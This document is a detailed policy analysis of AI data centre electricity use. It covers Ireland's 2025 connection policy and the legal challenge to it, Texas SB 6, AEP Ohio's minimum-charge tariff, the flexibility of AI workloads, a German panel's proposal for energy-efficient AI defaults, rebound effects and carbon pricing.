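By 2021 EirGrid was warning about the security of the electricity system. The Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the energy regulator, considered a formal moratorium on data centre connections but rejected it as contrary to government policy, according to Philip Lee. In November 2021 it instead told the network companies to offer a connection only where doing so was consistent with the system's needs. Few projects in Dublin could meet that condition, and William Fry's *CRU publishes long-awaited final policy on data centre connections* describes the result as a de facto moratorium.

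Fault current also limits where new generators can connect around Dublin. When a cable fails, every generator nearby feeds current into the fault until circuit breakers interrupt it. In parts of Dublin that current can exceed what the breakers can handle, and each new generator adds to it. EirGrid plans new 400-kilovolt lines that would let it split up the older network and reduce the fault current. Until it builds them, it cannot connect new generators to the lower-voltage lines around the city.

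### The Irish decision of December 2025

The regulator published its new policy on 12 December 2025. The policy's conditions depend on a site's maximum import capacity, the most power it may draw from the grid. The policy measures this in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and for a data centre one MVA is roughly one megawatt.

| Import capacity | Own generation or storage | Renewable power |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 MVA | None required | None required |
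| 1 to 10 MVA | A generating unit on the site that covers the full import capacity | 80% of annual demand |
| 10 MVA or more | A plant or store on the site or electrically close to it, with its own connection and meter | 80% of annual demand |

Plants in both of the larger groups must sell into the wholesale market. For the largest sites, EirGrid decides when the plant runs, so the plant serves the whole system and not just its owner. A site cannot start up or increase its demand before its plant is ready. In return, the site is exempt from the mandatory cuts that network companies can impose when electricity runs short, as Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) explains.

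The plant usually has to be larger than the site's demand because the rules "de-rate" it, counting only part of its capacity to allow for breakdowns. If a gas engine counts for 90% of its rated capacity, for example, a 100 MW data centre needs 111 MW of engines. A battery that lasts only two hours counts for much less. Most large sites will therefore probably choose gas, although the policy does not require it.

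The renewable condition is stricter than the EU's label or the proposed Greenhouse Gas Protocol rules in one respect, because the power must come from new projects. These must be in the Republic of Ireland and cannot receive support from a state scheme. The operator has six years from the day the site is switched on to reach 80%. It submits a plan with its application and reports its progress every year.

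A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year, and 80% of that is about 700 GWh. Generating this much would take about 267 MW of wind farms running at an average of 30% of their maximum output. The wind farms also count towards the generation requirement, at a de-rated share of their capacity. If wind counts for a tenth of its capacity and gas engines for 90%, the wind farms contribute 27 MW, and the operator can install about 81 MW of gas engines instead of 111 MW. These de-rating figures are illustrative, since the actual values come from the capacity market, which pays plants to be available.

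The match is annual, so the policy has the weakness that hourly matching is meant to fix. Additional supply is probably more important than hourly matching in a country that still needs a great deal of new wind and solar power, but the principle would have allowed the regulator to require both.

Network companies can enforce these conditions. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) allows the company to reduce a site's import capacity or disconnect it if a plant fails and the operator has no credible replacement. A G rating on the EU's label carries no comparable consequence.

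### Where new Irish sites can go

The policy replaced the Dublin moratorium with a requirement that each new site provide a generator. New sites in Dublin cannot meet this requirement because the local network cannot safely take more generators, so EirGrid treats the greater Dublin region as fully constrained.

Elsewhere, EirGrid thinks the grid could take 50 to 100 MW of new data centres in each of Galway, Limerick and Cork, or 150 to 300 MW in all. Developers have expressed interest in a further 6 GW. Many of the substations already have years of work scheduled, and EirGrid advises developers to assume that these areas cannot take new connections until the mid-2030s.

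If all 300 MW ran at full power, they would use about 2.6 TWh a year. According to the CRU, EirGrid expects data centres to add twice that, about 5.2 TWh, between 2025 and 2034 under existing contracts, which would raise their share of national demand to 31%. The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reports a later projection, presented to a parliamentary committee, of about 35% by 2035. The new conditions apply only to applications made since the decision, so they do not affect most of the growth Ireland expects over the next decade.

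### Emissions and the Irish court case

The regulator did not limit emissions. It maintains that Ireland's Climate Act does not expand its powers and that it therefore cannot impose emissions caps or offsets through connection rules. It based the 80% condition on a separate duty to take account of renewable energy policy.

How much the condition cuts emissions depends on how quickly the wind and solar farms start operating. The 100 MW site would use 5,256 GWh in its first six years. If the farms started only at the end of that period and gas plants emitting 400 grams per kWh met all the demand until then, emissions would be about 2.1 million tonnes. If the renewable share instead rose steadily from zero to 80%, the total would be roughly 1.3 million tonnes. From the seventh year, gas plants supplying the remaining 20% would emit about 70,000 tonnes a year, plus any emissions from covering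 hours when the farms produce too little.

Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and the legal charity ClientEarth challenged the policy in the High Court in April 2026. They argue that it will lock in decades of higher emissions, in breach of Irish and European law. In *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026), ClientEarth objects to the six-year period and to the exclusion of backup generation, which often burns gas, from the 80%. The objection to the six-year period is stronger, since a site's own plant may run for few hours if EirGrid has cheaper power.

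The High Court began hearing a challenge to the regulator's data centre energy policy in November (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). The regulator's lawyers argued that its primary role is to protect security of supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026). Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin member of the European Parliament, thinks the Supreme Court has already undermined the regulator's position with its ruling in Coolglass, a case about public bodies' duties under the Climate Act. She has called for the regulator to start again (*Supreme Court ruling leaves CRU data centre policy legally untenable*). EirGrid has warned applicants that the rules may change and that they proceed at their own risk.

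The industry's trade body, Digital Infrastructure Ireland, welcomed the decision when it came out, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables*. But the industry complains about cost and delay. The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026) reports that by October 2026 industry critics were warning that slow connections deter developers. Philip Lee doubts that the power plants will be easy to finance, because they can bid only for one-year contracts in the capacity market. A developer also needs planning permission for the data centre, the power plant and the renewable projects, and opponents can appeal against each one.

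Data centres will also compete with the state's support scheme for wind and solar projects. A wind farm that would otherwise have won state support adds no clean power when it sells to a data centre instead, yet it would still pass the policy's check that a project is new and unsubsidised.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

In Texas, nobody knows how much of the requested demand is real. A developer looking for a site can ask several utilities to connect the same project. If it asks five of them for 200 MW each, grid planners see 1,000 MW of new demand when at most 200 MW will appear. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on 20 June 2025 (Bracewell, 2025), is partly meant to remove duplicate requests from the forecasts.

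Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* lists what a large customer must do before a utility studies its request to connect. The customer must pay $100,000 for the study and disclose whether it controls the site. It must also disclose any substantially similar project in Texas that might replace this one, and any backup generation that could serve at least half its demand.

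The fee alone will not deter developers, since a 100 MW data centre costs well over a billion dollars to build. The duty to disclose duplicate requests is more useful, as long as utilities can compare the disclosures. The law also requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas to set a standard for financial commitments. The size of the required commitment will probably do the most to discourage speculative requests.

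The second part of the law deals with emergencies. When supply falls so far short of demand that the grid operator, ERCOT, orders blackouts, utilities must be able to cut off data centres and other large customers that are not critical. This applies to sites that connect to the high-voltage network after 31 December 2025. Such blackouts are rare, and the worst in recent memory, during the winter storm of February 2021, lasted about 70 hours. The rule could keep the power on in many homes, but cuts this short barely change a site's annual emissions.

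SB 6 also sets up a voluntary scheme in which ERCOT pays customers of 75 MW or more to reduce their demand before an emergency develops. They get 24 hours' notice, according to Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*. They can slow down their computing or switch to backup generators, according to Utility Dive. Switching to generators relieves the grid as much as slowing down computing does, but it doesn't reduce the electricity used.

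Much of the law's effect depends on rules that it leaves to the commission, which opened its implementation project on 30 June 2025, according to McGuireWoods. The commission has until the end of 2026 to amend its rules on how customers share the cost of transmission, according to BillTrack50. Under the existing method, a large customer's share depends on its demand during the grid's peak in each of the four summer months. A data centre that normally draws 100 MW but drops to 40 MW during those four brief peaks pays all year as a 40 MW customer. This rewards flexibility, but the lines must still carry the site's full 100 MW at other times, and other customers pay the difference.

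### AEP Ohio's minimum charge

Ohio's tariff charges customers for the capacity they ask for. AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and other parts of the state, had stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio while it worked out how much its network could carry. In May 2024 it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a separate tariff.

Two groups offered rival settlements that October, one backed by Microsoft, Google and Amazon's data centre business, and the other by AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart. The commission adopted the second settlement on 9 July 2025 (PUCO, 2025). Its order also required AEP Ohio to lift its moratorium.

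AEP Ohio's tariff applies to new data centres above 25 MW. They must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they subscribe to, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*. They must also post collateral and pay a fee if they leave early. The minimum charge rises over the first years, while the customer is still installing servers.

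Suppose a site reserves 100 MW and uses a steady 60 MW. The utility charges $10 a month for each kilowatt of demand. The operator buys its electricity from a separate supplier, as large customers in Ohio can, at $50 per MWh. Both prices are illustrative.

| Monthly bill | Network charge | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 60 MW, no minimum | $600,000 | $2,190,000 | $2,790,000 |
| Uses 60 MW, 85% minimum | $850,000 | $2,190,000 | $3,040,000 |
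| Cuts use to 50 MW, 85% minimum | $850,000 | $1,825,000 | $2,675,000 |
| Raises use to 85 MW, 85% minimum | $850,000 | $3,102,500 | $3,952,500 |

The minimum costs the operator $250,000 a month. If it then cuts its demand by 10 MW by installing better chips, its network charge stays the same and it saves only $365,000 on electricity, compared with the $465,000 it would have saved without the minimum. If its electricity contract also commits it to a fixed volume, it could save almost nothing. The operator can also add 25 MW of servers without paying any more for the network, so the tariff gives it a reason to add them.

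The tariff rewards operators that request capacity close to what they expect to use. An operator that expects to use 60 MW can reserve 71 MW, which makes its minimum billed demand about 60 MW. The utility then builds for 71 MW instead of 100 MW, and other customers are less likely to end up paying for unused equipment.

AEP Ohio had around 30 GW of data centre requests before the tariff and reported about 13 GW in the autumn of 2025, after it had asked developers to commit. Much of the 17 GW difference was probably duplicate requests or speculative projects. Some developers may also have moved to another utility or state, or decided to generate their own power. The tariff therefore improved the forecast, but the drop in requests is not a measure of how much electricity demand it prevented.

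The tariff does not address emissions. A site's network charge is the same whether its electricity comes from coal or wind, and whether it runs at noon or in the evening. The tariff also covers only one utility's new customers. If a project moves to a dirtier grid next door, AEP Ohio's shorter queue looks like a success, but emissions increase elsewhere.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposed the tariff as discriminatory and worries that utilities will extend the approach to factories (*PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs*, 2025). The commission answered that data centres bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers do not, according to a summary by EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. This seems right for speculative projects, since a steel mill rarely asks several utilities for the same connection.

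A witness for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association testified that the tariff could create several billion dollars in new costs for customers. The association also points out that AEP told investors the contractual minimums were helping to raise its revenue (*AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025)). Higher revenue from data centres can lower everyone else's rates, but only once the regulator takes it into account when setting rates. In April 2026 Ohio's utilities commission let AEP Ohio collect another $11 million a year from its customers, far less than the $97 million it had wanted, and add a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centres (WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026)).

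### Companies' pledges to pay

Large AI companies now voluntarily promise much of what Ohio requires. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. In February Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need, and in March several large technology companies signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House.

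These promises are easiest to keep for a new substation or power line, because the utility knows what it cost and which customer needed it. It is harder to compensate customers for higher electricity prices. If new data centres push the wholesale price from $50 to $52 per MWh in a region where other customers use 100 TWh a year, those customers pay $200 million more a year, and no invoice shows which data centre caused the increase.

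A pledge also binds only the companies that make it, for as long as they choose, whereas a tariff applies to every developer in the utility's area. Households have reason to prefer the tariff. The Irish Times' *Households 'put on the hook' for cost of data centre expansion* (2026) covers a report suggesting that Irish consumers already pay disproportionately more for electricity than large data centres do.

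### How flexible AI computing can be

Operators used to treat curtailment as impractical because customers expect websites and payment systems to work at all times. But much AI work can be delayed. Training runs save progress at regular checkpoints, so operators can pause them and resume later. Operators can also cap the power each chip draws or give a job fewer chips, as *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes.

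Emerald AI, a start-up that sells software for this purpose, tested the idea in 2025 on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports that the software twice cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours during peak demand. The software slowed or paused the more flexible jobs, while the others still met their agreed level of service.

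The software took 15 minutes to lower the cluster's power use and 15 minutes to raise it again. It then kept power use below its earlier level, because the delayed work could otherwise have caused a second peak. The gradual change also matters for the grid. In Ireland, data centres have disconnected from the grid within moments of small voltage disturbances, and the sudden loss of demand has disturbed the frequency of the whole system.

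At 400 watts a chip, the cluster's accelerators draw about 100 kW, a thousandth of the demand of a 100 MW site. The developer of the software also ran the test and chose jobs with a range of priorities. The result is good evidence that the method works on a mixed set of AI jobs, but weaker evidence that it would work at a site that mostly answers chatbot requests, where pausing would leave users waiting. An operator with several sites could, however, send those requests to another region.

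Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) how much constant new demand US grids could take without exceeding the peaks they are already built for. Power systems have to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of their capacity is unused the rest of the time. They took hourly demand in 22 regions, which together cover about 95% of the country's peak, and added new load until staying within existing peaks would require cutting a set share of the new load's annual energy use.

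| Share of annual energy given up | New load | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

At 0.25%, a 100 MW site would give up the equivalent of 22 hours at full power each year. Most cuts would be partial, like the one in Phoenix, so they would be spread over more hours. The calculation gives upper limits because it does not check whether local lines can carry the power to each site. Flexible demand would not solve Dublin's short-circuit problem, for example.

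Flexibility also does little for the climate by itself. If developers built all 76 GW of data centres and ran them almost constantly, they would use about 660 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Much of that electricity would come from running existing gas and coal plants for longer. Because flexibility makes connecting data centres cheaper and quicker, it may raise total emissions unless new clean power is added at the same time. Operators have little reason to offer flexibility without payment or a faster connection, and the EU's label will record whether a site can adjust its demand but will not grade that ability.

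### Diesel and gas on the site

Operators that do not want to interrupt their computing can run backup generators instead, which the voluntary scheme in Texas allows. A 100 MW site that ran on diesel for 20 hours a year, at 750 grams of CO2 per kWh, would emit 1,500 tonnes, compared with about 350,000 tonnes from a year's electricity on a grid at 400 grams. The added carbon is small, but the exhaust is a bigger concern for people living nearby, especially if dozens of neighbouring data centres start their engines on the same hot afternoon.

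Generators that run all year are a much greater risk to the climate. If the same site ran entirely on small gas turbines at 550 grams per kWh, it would emit about 130,000 tonnes a year more than on the 400-gram grid. On a coal-heavy grid at 700 grams, the turbines would lower its emissions by a similar amount. Slow or demanding connection rules make on-site gas generation more attractive, as they already have in the United States.

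Irish government policy opposes data centres that stay off the electricity grid and run mainly on their own fossil-fuel plants. Even so, 17 planned data centres have applied for gas connections. Their combined peak demand could equal that of six large gas power stations or 2.6 million homes, according to Data Centre Review's *Data centres could have gas supplies cut under new Irish rules*. The gas network could supply them in a normal cold winter but might struggle in a severe one.

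In 2026 the regulator proposed giving new industrial customers only interruptible gas connections, in exchange for a discount, and took comments until 5 August (CRU (2026)). The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) reports the proposal and the regulator's warning about extreme cold. Gas-fired generators that sell into the wholesale market would be exempt. The December decision requires large data centres to provide this kind of generator, so the plants most likely to burn gas for them would keep a firm supply.

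## A German proposal to make efficient models the default

Rules for grid connections limit how much power a data centre may draw, but the provider chooses which model produces each answer and how long it reasons before replying. In April 2026 five academics advising Germany's environment ministry proposed rules for those choices. Their paper, *Towards a Sustainable and Competitive AI Economy* (Gupta, Hacker and colleagues, 2026), recommends that AI services keep advanced reasoning off unless the user turns it on, and let users make the most energy-efficient suitable model their default.

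### The panel's advice

The ministry convened the panel in March 2025, and its members have presented their findings to the environment minister, Carsten Schneider, according to Hertie School's *Lynn Kaack advises federal officials on AI and sustainability* (2026). They work on computer science, law, public policy and AI ethics at universities in Germany and the United States. Their paper is advisory. The EU would probably have to turn it into law, since the same chatbots serve every member state and several of the recommendations would change the AI Act.

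Only half of the proposal is a true default. Reasoning would be off until a user turns it on, and the switch would show that it uses more energy. The efficient model, however, would be an option that each user has to choose. The panel cites as precedent the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The panel complains that platforms made that option cumbersome and did not remember the user's choice. An efficient-model option could have the same problems, so turning reasoning off by default is likely to matter more.

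The efficient model must handle "the required modality", such as text or images, but the panel sets no minimum quality. A provider could therefore comply by offering a tiny model that most users would soon abandon. A usable rule would need a quality threshold and someone to raise it as models improve.

Gupta and colleagues also want search engines, browsers and coding tools to have a prominent switch that turns off generative AI for the whole session. They would extend the AI Act's energy reporting to inference, with a standard method, published figures and independent audits. Government buyers would favour vendors that meet efficiency standards, and data centre operators would report training and inference separately.

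### Model size, reasoning and routing

A larger model generally does more arithmetic for each token, but total size can be a poor guide to energy use because some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of 46 models for ML.ENERGY, a benchmarking project at the University of Michigan. A conventional model with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a mixture of experts with 30 billion.

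Reasoning adds tokens and can raise the energy used for each one. Chung and colleagues had the conventional model, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, answer ordinary chat messages without reasoning and hard problems with it. The average answer was 627 tokens long in chat and 7,035 on the hard problems. Longer answers also fill the chip's memory, so it could serve only a quarter as many requests at once, and the energy per token doubled. Together, these effects raised the chip's energy use per answer 23-fold, from 0.026 Wh to 0.61 Wh.

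Providers can also use a router, software that picks a model for each request, as ChatGPT does. The developer chooses what the router is trained to optimize. *MeterRouter* (2026) trained one to respond to the price of a large model. The router sent the first step to that model in 92% of questions at a tenth of the normal price, in 23% at the normal price and in none at ten times the normal price. Accuracy fell from 75% at the lowest price to 67% at the highest. A provider could train a router on watt-hours in the same way, but none has published how much energy its router saves.

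The panel makes an exception for routers. Reasoning would not have to be off by default if empirical studies showed that automatic routing was significantly more energy-efficient than letting users choose. For example, if an answer took 0.3 Wh without reasoning and 1.1 Wh with it, a router would save 0.8 Wh each time it avoided reasoning that a user would have turned on.

| 1,000 requests | Share answered with reasoning | Energy |
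|---|---|---|
| Reasoning always on | 100% | 1,100 Wh |
| Off by default, some users turn it on | 20% | 460 Wh |
| Router decides | 10% | 380 Wh |

The default saves 58% compared with leaving reasoning on, but it would waste energy if it replaced a router this selective. Only providers know how selective their routers are, so the exception gives those that want to keep their routers a reason to publish measurements.

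A default that gives bad answers can also use extra energy, because people ask again. If a user tries without reasoning and repeats the question with it after a failure, the average energy use is 0.3 Wh plus 1.1 Wh times the failure rate. This is less than the 1.1 Wh for using reasoning from the start as long as fewer than 73% of first attempts fail, so starting without reasoning saves energy on average even for fairly hard questions. The bigger risk is that users won't notice a wrong answer.

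### Measurements of the gap

The panel relies on the AI Energy Score, a project backed by Hugging Face and Salesforce that gives models star ratings. The project found that reasoning models use 30 times more energy than other models on average, and 150 to 700 times more in specific cases. Newer studies mostly find smaller gaps, and the gap shrinks as the comparison becomes more like for like.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares reasoning models with others of similar size. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) makes a closer comparison by running the same models on the same questions with reasoning on and off. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) also compares reasoning on and off, but for one model on two sets of maths problems.

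| Source | Comparison | Energy with reasoning, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | Different models, one request at a time | 30 on average, 150–700 for some |
| Chung and colleagues | Hard problems with reasoning, chat without | 25 on average |
| *MÖVE* | Different models of similar size | 14.3 for small models, 3.7 for medium, 1.7 for very large |
| Yang and Armour | Same model, same questions, 44 pairs | 3.7 on average |
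| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | Same model, same questions | 1.8 on competition problems, 1.2 on easier ones |

The 3.7 figure is probably the best guide to the effect of the switch itself, since the larger figures also reflect harder questions or different models. The last row is low partly because a model can still work through a problem at length in its answer when its reasoning mode is off, and this one wrote almost 6,000 tokens per competition problem even then.

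Reasoning raised the average score across Yang and Armour's seven benchmarks by a median of 4.5 points out of 100, but eight of the 44 pairs scored worse with it. Some of those losses came from the test's limit on answer length, which cut off 17% of reasoning answers. When allowed longer answers, four reasoning models gained 7 to 25 points on competition maths and 6 to 21 on coding, but used up to 6.1 times as much energy. Reasoning models had the highest score in every size class, so turning reasoning off by default would hurt people with hard problems unless they knew they could turn it on.

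For most other uses, the loss in quality looks small. In each size class, a model without reasoning came within five points of the best score while using a quarter to a sixth of the energy. One model with reasoning scored 77.6 and used 27 times as much energy as a model without reasoning that scored 79.5. Choosing a good model can therefore save more energy than choosing a small one. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) describes a model with 0.8 billion parameters that used about ten times the energy of similar models because it reasons by default.

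These results are also relevant to the Commission's idea of an energy label for AI. Yang and Armour found that models ranked almost the same by energy use on four hardware platforms, although absolute energy use varied widely. A rating on one reference chip could therefore rank models reliably, at least on busy servers, even if it misstated the energy use of a given service.

### What users pay

Many people use a chatbot for free or for a flat monthly fee, so until they reach a usage limit, another request costs them nothing, even if the model uses reasoning. The provider pays for the extra computing. Under a flat fee, it therefore has a stronger motive than its customers to use efficient models, as long as doing so doesn't drive customers away.

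Developers and many companies pay by the token. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tunguz (2026) lists OpenAI's prices from 30 July 2026. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, and the smaller Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20. A request with 1,000 tokens read and 400 written would cost 1.7 cents on Sol and 0.07 cents on Luna. These customers have a clear reason to choose a smaller model and ask for shorter answers.

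Token prices tend to be higher for models that use more energy, but they track energy use poorly. Sol costs 25 times as much as Luna, while by the CLEER dashboard's estimates, OpenAI's and Anthropic's large models use nearly four times as much energy as their smaller ones. OpenAI had also just cut Luna's price by 80%, and the model's energy use is unlikely to have fallen that much at the same time. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same capability, a gap that probably reflects competition and development costs much more than electricity.

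Electricity is too small a part of the price to affect it much. If the request above uses 0.3 Wh and electricity costs 10 cents per kWh, the power costs $0.00003, or about 4% of Luna's price and 0.2% of Sol's. Even if Sol used ten times as much energy, electricity would be under 2% of its price.

Token counts are also a flawed proxy for energy use. Ranking models by token count put 18% to 24% of the pairs that Yang and Armour compared in the wrong order. Two Google models generated nearly the same number of tokens, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

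### Whether people respond to energy information

Few experiments have tested how people react to energy information in a chatbot. The most relevant is *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), in which participants chose between a high-performance model and a small, efficient one. Showing them energy use raised the odds of choosing the small model more than 12-fold. A 12-fold increase in odds would, for example, raise its share from 20% to 75%. The interface affected participants' choices more than their existing attitudes to the environment did.

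That is a very large effect for a nudge. But showing energy use also lowered satisfaction and made people think less of the model's quality. Over months, users disappointed with the small model may switch back to a larger one and stay there. The experiment also tested showing people information when they choose a model, whereas the panel proposes a default that applies even to people who never think about the choice. The default's effect depends on how many users would find and use the switch, which only a provider could measure at scale.

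Some researchers object to aiming at users at all. According to *Gut gemeint, schlecht gerechnet* (Glismann, 2026), they criticised a UN University report on AI's footprint for giving people tips on changing their behaviour instead of insisting on companies' responsibility. The German panel largely avoids this problem because it puts the main duty on providers.

A reasoning default for chat would also leave most of a heavy user's energy use unchanged. In Bahi's example of a day's use, replacing the three reasoning answers with short ones would save about 13 Wh out of roughly 170, or 8%, because one agent task accounts for most of the total. A default for how much reasoning a coding agent does at each step would probably save more, but with a greater risk of failed work.

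### When efficiency raises total energy use

Suppose a service handles 100 million tasks a day at 1 Wh each, using 100 MWh. If the provider halves the energy per task and use stays the same, the total falls to 50 MWh. But if the service becomes cheaper and faster as a result and people triple their use, the 300 million daily tasks use 150 MWh, 50% more than before.

*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) gives the usual measure:

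Rebound effect (%) = (1 − actual reduction ÷ expected reduction) × 100

Energy consumption in the example was expected to fall by 50% but rose by 50%, so the rebound effect is 200%. If usage had risen by only 40%, energy consumption would have been 70 MWh, a reduction of 30%, and the rebound effect would have been 40%. When the rebound effect is above 100%, greater efficiency increases total energy consumption. This is known as backfire, or as Jevons' paradox after the economist who described it for coal in 1865. Studies of whole economies have estimated the rebound effect at 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run, and at 87% for Spain.

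Total energy use rises when the number of tasks grows by a larger factor than the energy per task shrinks. Economists express this condition using price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls in step with the energy per task, e, and the elasticity is ε, total energy use is proportional to e^(1 − ε), so greater efficiency lowers the total when ε is below 1 and raises it when ε is above 1. If use triples when the price halves, the elasticity is about 1.6. If the energy per task halved but the price fell by only 30%, the elasticity would have to exceed about 1.9 for total energy use to rise.

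Demirer and colleagues used data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many developers' models. Their preliminary short-run price elasticities are just above one, and they conclude that there is "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects". Their estimates do suggest that any backfire would be small. But at an elasticity of 1.1, halving both energy and price per unit of use would raise use 2.14-fold and total energy by 7%, so the efficiency gain would save no energy. Part of the measured response may come from customers who switched from other models, in which case total demand responds less. In the long run, total demand may respond more, as companies build new products on cheap models.

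*State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter's records, describes demand as inelastic overall. Very cheap models were the exception, with total use rising sharply because people ran longer texts and more repeated attempts through them. Customers also spend savings on better models, a kind of rebound that a count of tokens alone would miss. The median capability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a later version of the Demirer study quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

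*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from about 12 billion tokens in early 2024 to 164 trillion by October 2026. No plausible efficiency gain could offset an increase of more than 13,000-fold. But OpenRouter also won customers from elsewhere, and agents became useful over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from lower prices. Meta similarly reported that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025).

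Data centres' earlier history is more encouraging. Rottenberg and colleagues note that their workload grew by 340% while their energy use rose by only 20% to 70%, so efficiency gains offset most of the growth. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that this will not happen again, because providers can always use efficiency gains for deeper reasoning. The IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will double by 2030 even assuming large efficiency gains, which fits the more pessimistic view.

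An efficient default could produce a rebound even where users pay a flat fee. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July 2026 that the company would spend $220 billion during the year and still lack the capacity to meet demand, according to Tunguz. When chips are that scarce, a provider will probably sell the computing it saves on chat to other customers. The default then lets the same data centres serve more people, which is useful, but it may not reduce their electricity use.

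### Taxes, carbon prices and caps

An energy tax or a carbon price applies to every kilowatt-hour, including those that a rebound adds. Gupta and colleagues consider carbon pricing one of the most effective tools and think it is easier to introduce than efficiency standards for models. In the EU, power stations that burn fossil fuels must already buy an allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit, and they pass the cost on in electricity prices.

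At an illustrative carbon price of €80 a tonne, a gas plant emitting 400 grams of CO2 per kWh pays €32 per MWh. If that cost feeds fully into the market price, a 100 MW data centre pays €28 million more a year, which gives its operator a good reason to sign a contract with a wind farm. A 0.3 Wh request costs about a thousandth of a cent more, and a 150 Wh agent task about half a cent more. Users would not notice increases this small, and flat subscriptions would hide them.

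A carbon price would also have a modest effect on companies' use of computing, because chips cost far more than the power to run them. For one level of output, Yang and Armour put the hardware at $24,000 to $34,000 and its electricity at $500 to $1,700 a year. Over four years, doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by roughly 6% to 22%. At an elasticity of 1.1, use would fall by about 6% to 20% if providers charged only for hardware and electricity and passed on the whole increase. They also charge for much else, so the real effect would be smaller. A carbon price is therefore better at changing where the electricity comes from than at limiting how much AI people use.

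*Position* (2026) argues for taxing tokens directly, on the grounds that AI threatens jobs and equality. Such a tax could be large enough to change behaviour, but it would be a flawed energy policy because token counts don't reliably reflect energy use. An efficient model that writes long answers would be taxed more than a wasteful one that writes short answers. The paper also proposes delaying the tax until AI transforms economic growth, so that cheaper AI could spread first.

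A cap fixes the total instead of the price. The EU's trading system already caps the combined emissions of power stations and heavy industry, so when data centres use more electricity, allowances become more expensive and others have to emit less. This also weakens the climate case for efficient defaults in Europe, because when chatbot users save electricity, this frees allowances that a steelworks can buy, unless the EU cancels them. Savings at data centres in places without a cap do reduce emissions. The nearest thing to a cap on AI's electricity use is a site's grid connection, which limits the site's power but not the number of sites.

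The usual objection to carbon prices is that data centres will move to countries without them. Bitkom's *Rechtsgutachten* (2026), a press release from the German digital industry's association, calls for electricity price relief to prevent this. It notes that the Commission excluded data centres when it approved cheaper industrial power in Germany. Gupta and colleagues cite a first assessment that found the risk small, because operators can pass on costs and many customers need their data kept nearby. The finding is plausible for services with strict data rules but less so for training, which can run almost anywhere.

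The German government has sided with the industry on this point. Its data centre strategy, *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), was published a month before the panel's paper and commits the government to lobbying the Commission to include data centres in electricity price compensation, according to the consultancy PwC. Compensation refunds part of the carbon cost in an energy-intensive company's electricity bill, and data centres did not qualify when the strategy came out. In November 2026 the Commission approved Germany's scheme until 2030, as the environment ministry announced in *Klimafreundliche Transformation der Industrie* (2026). The panel would exclude data centres from the scheme unless they had to meet very stringent standards on efficiency, renewable power and waste heat.
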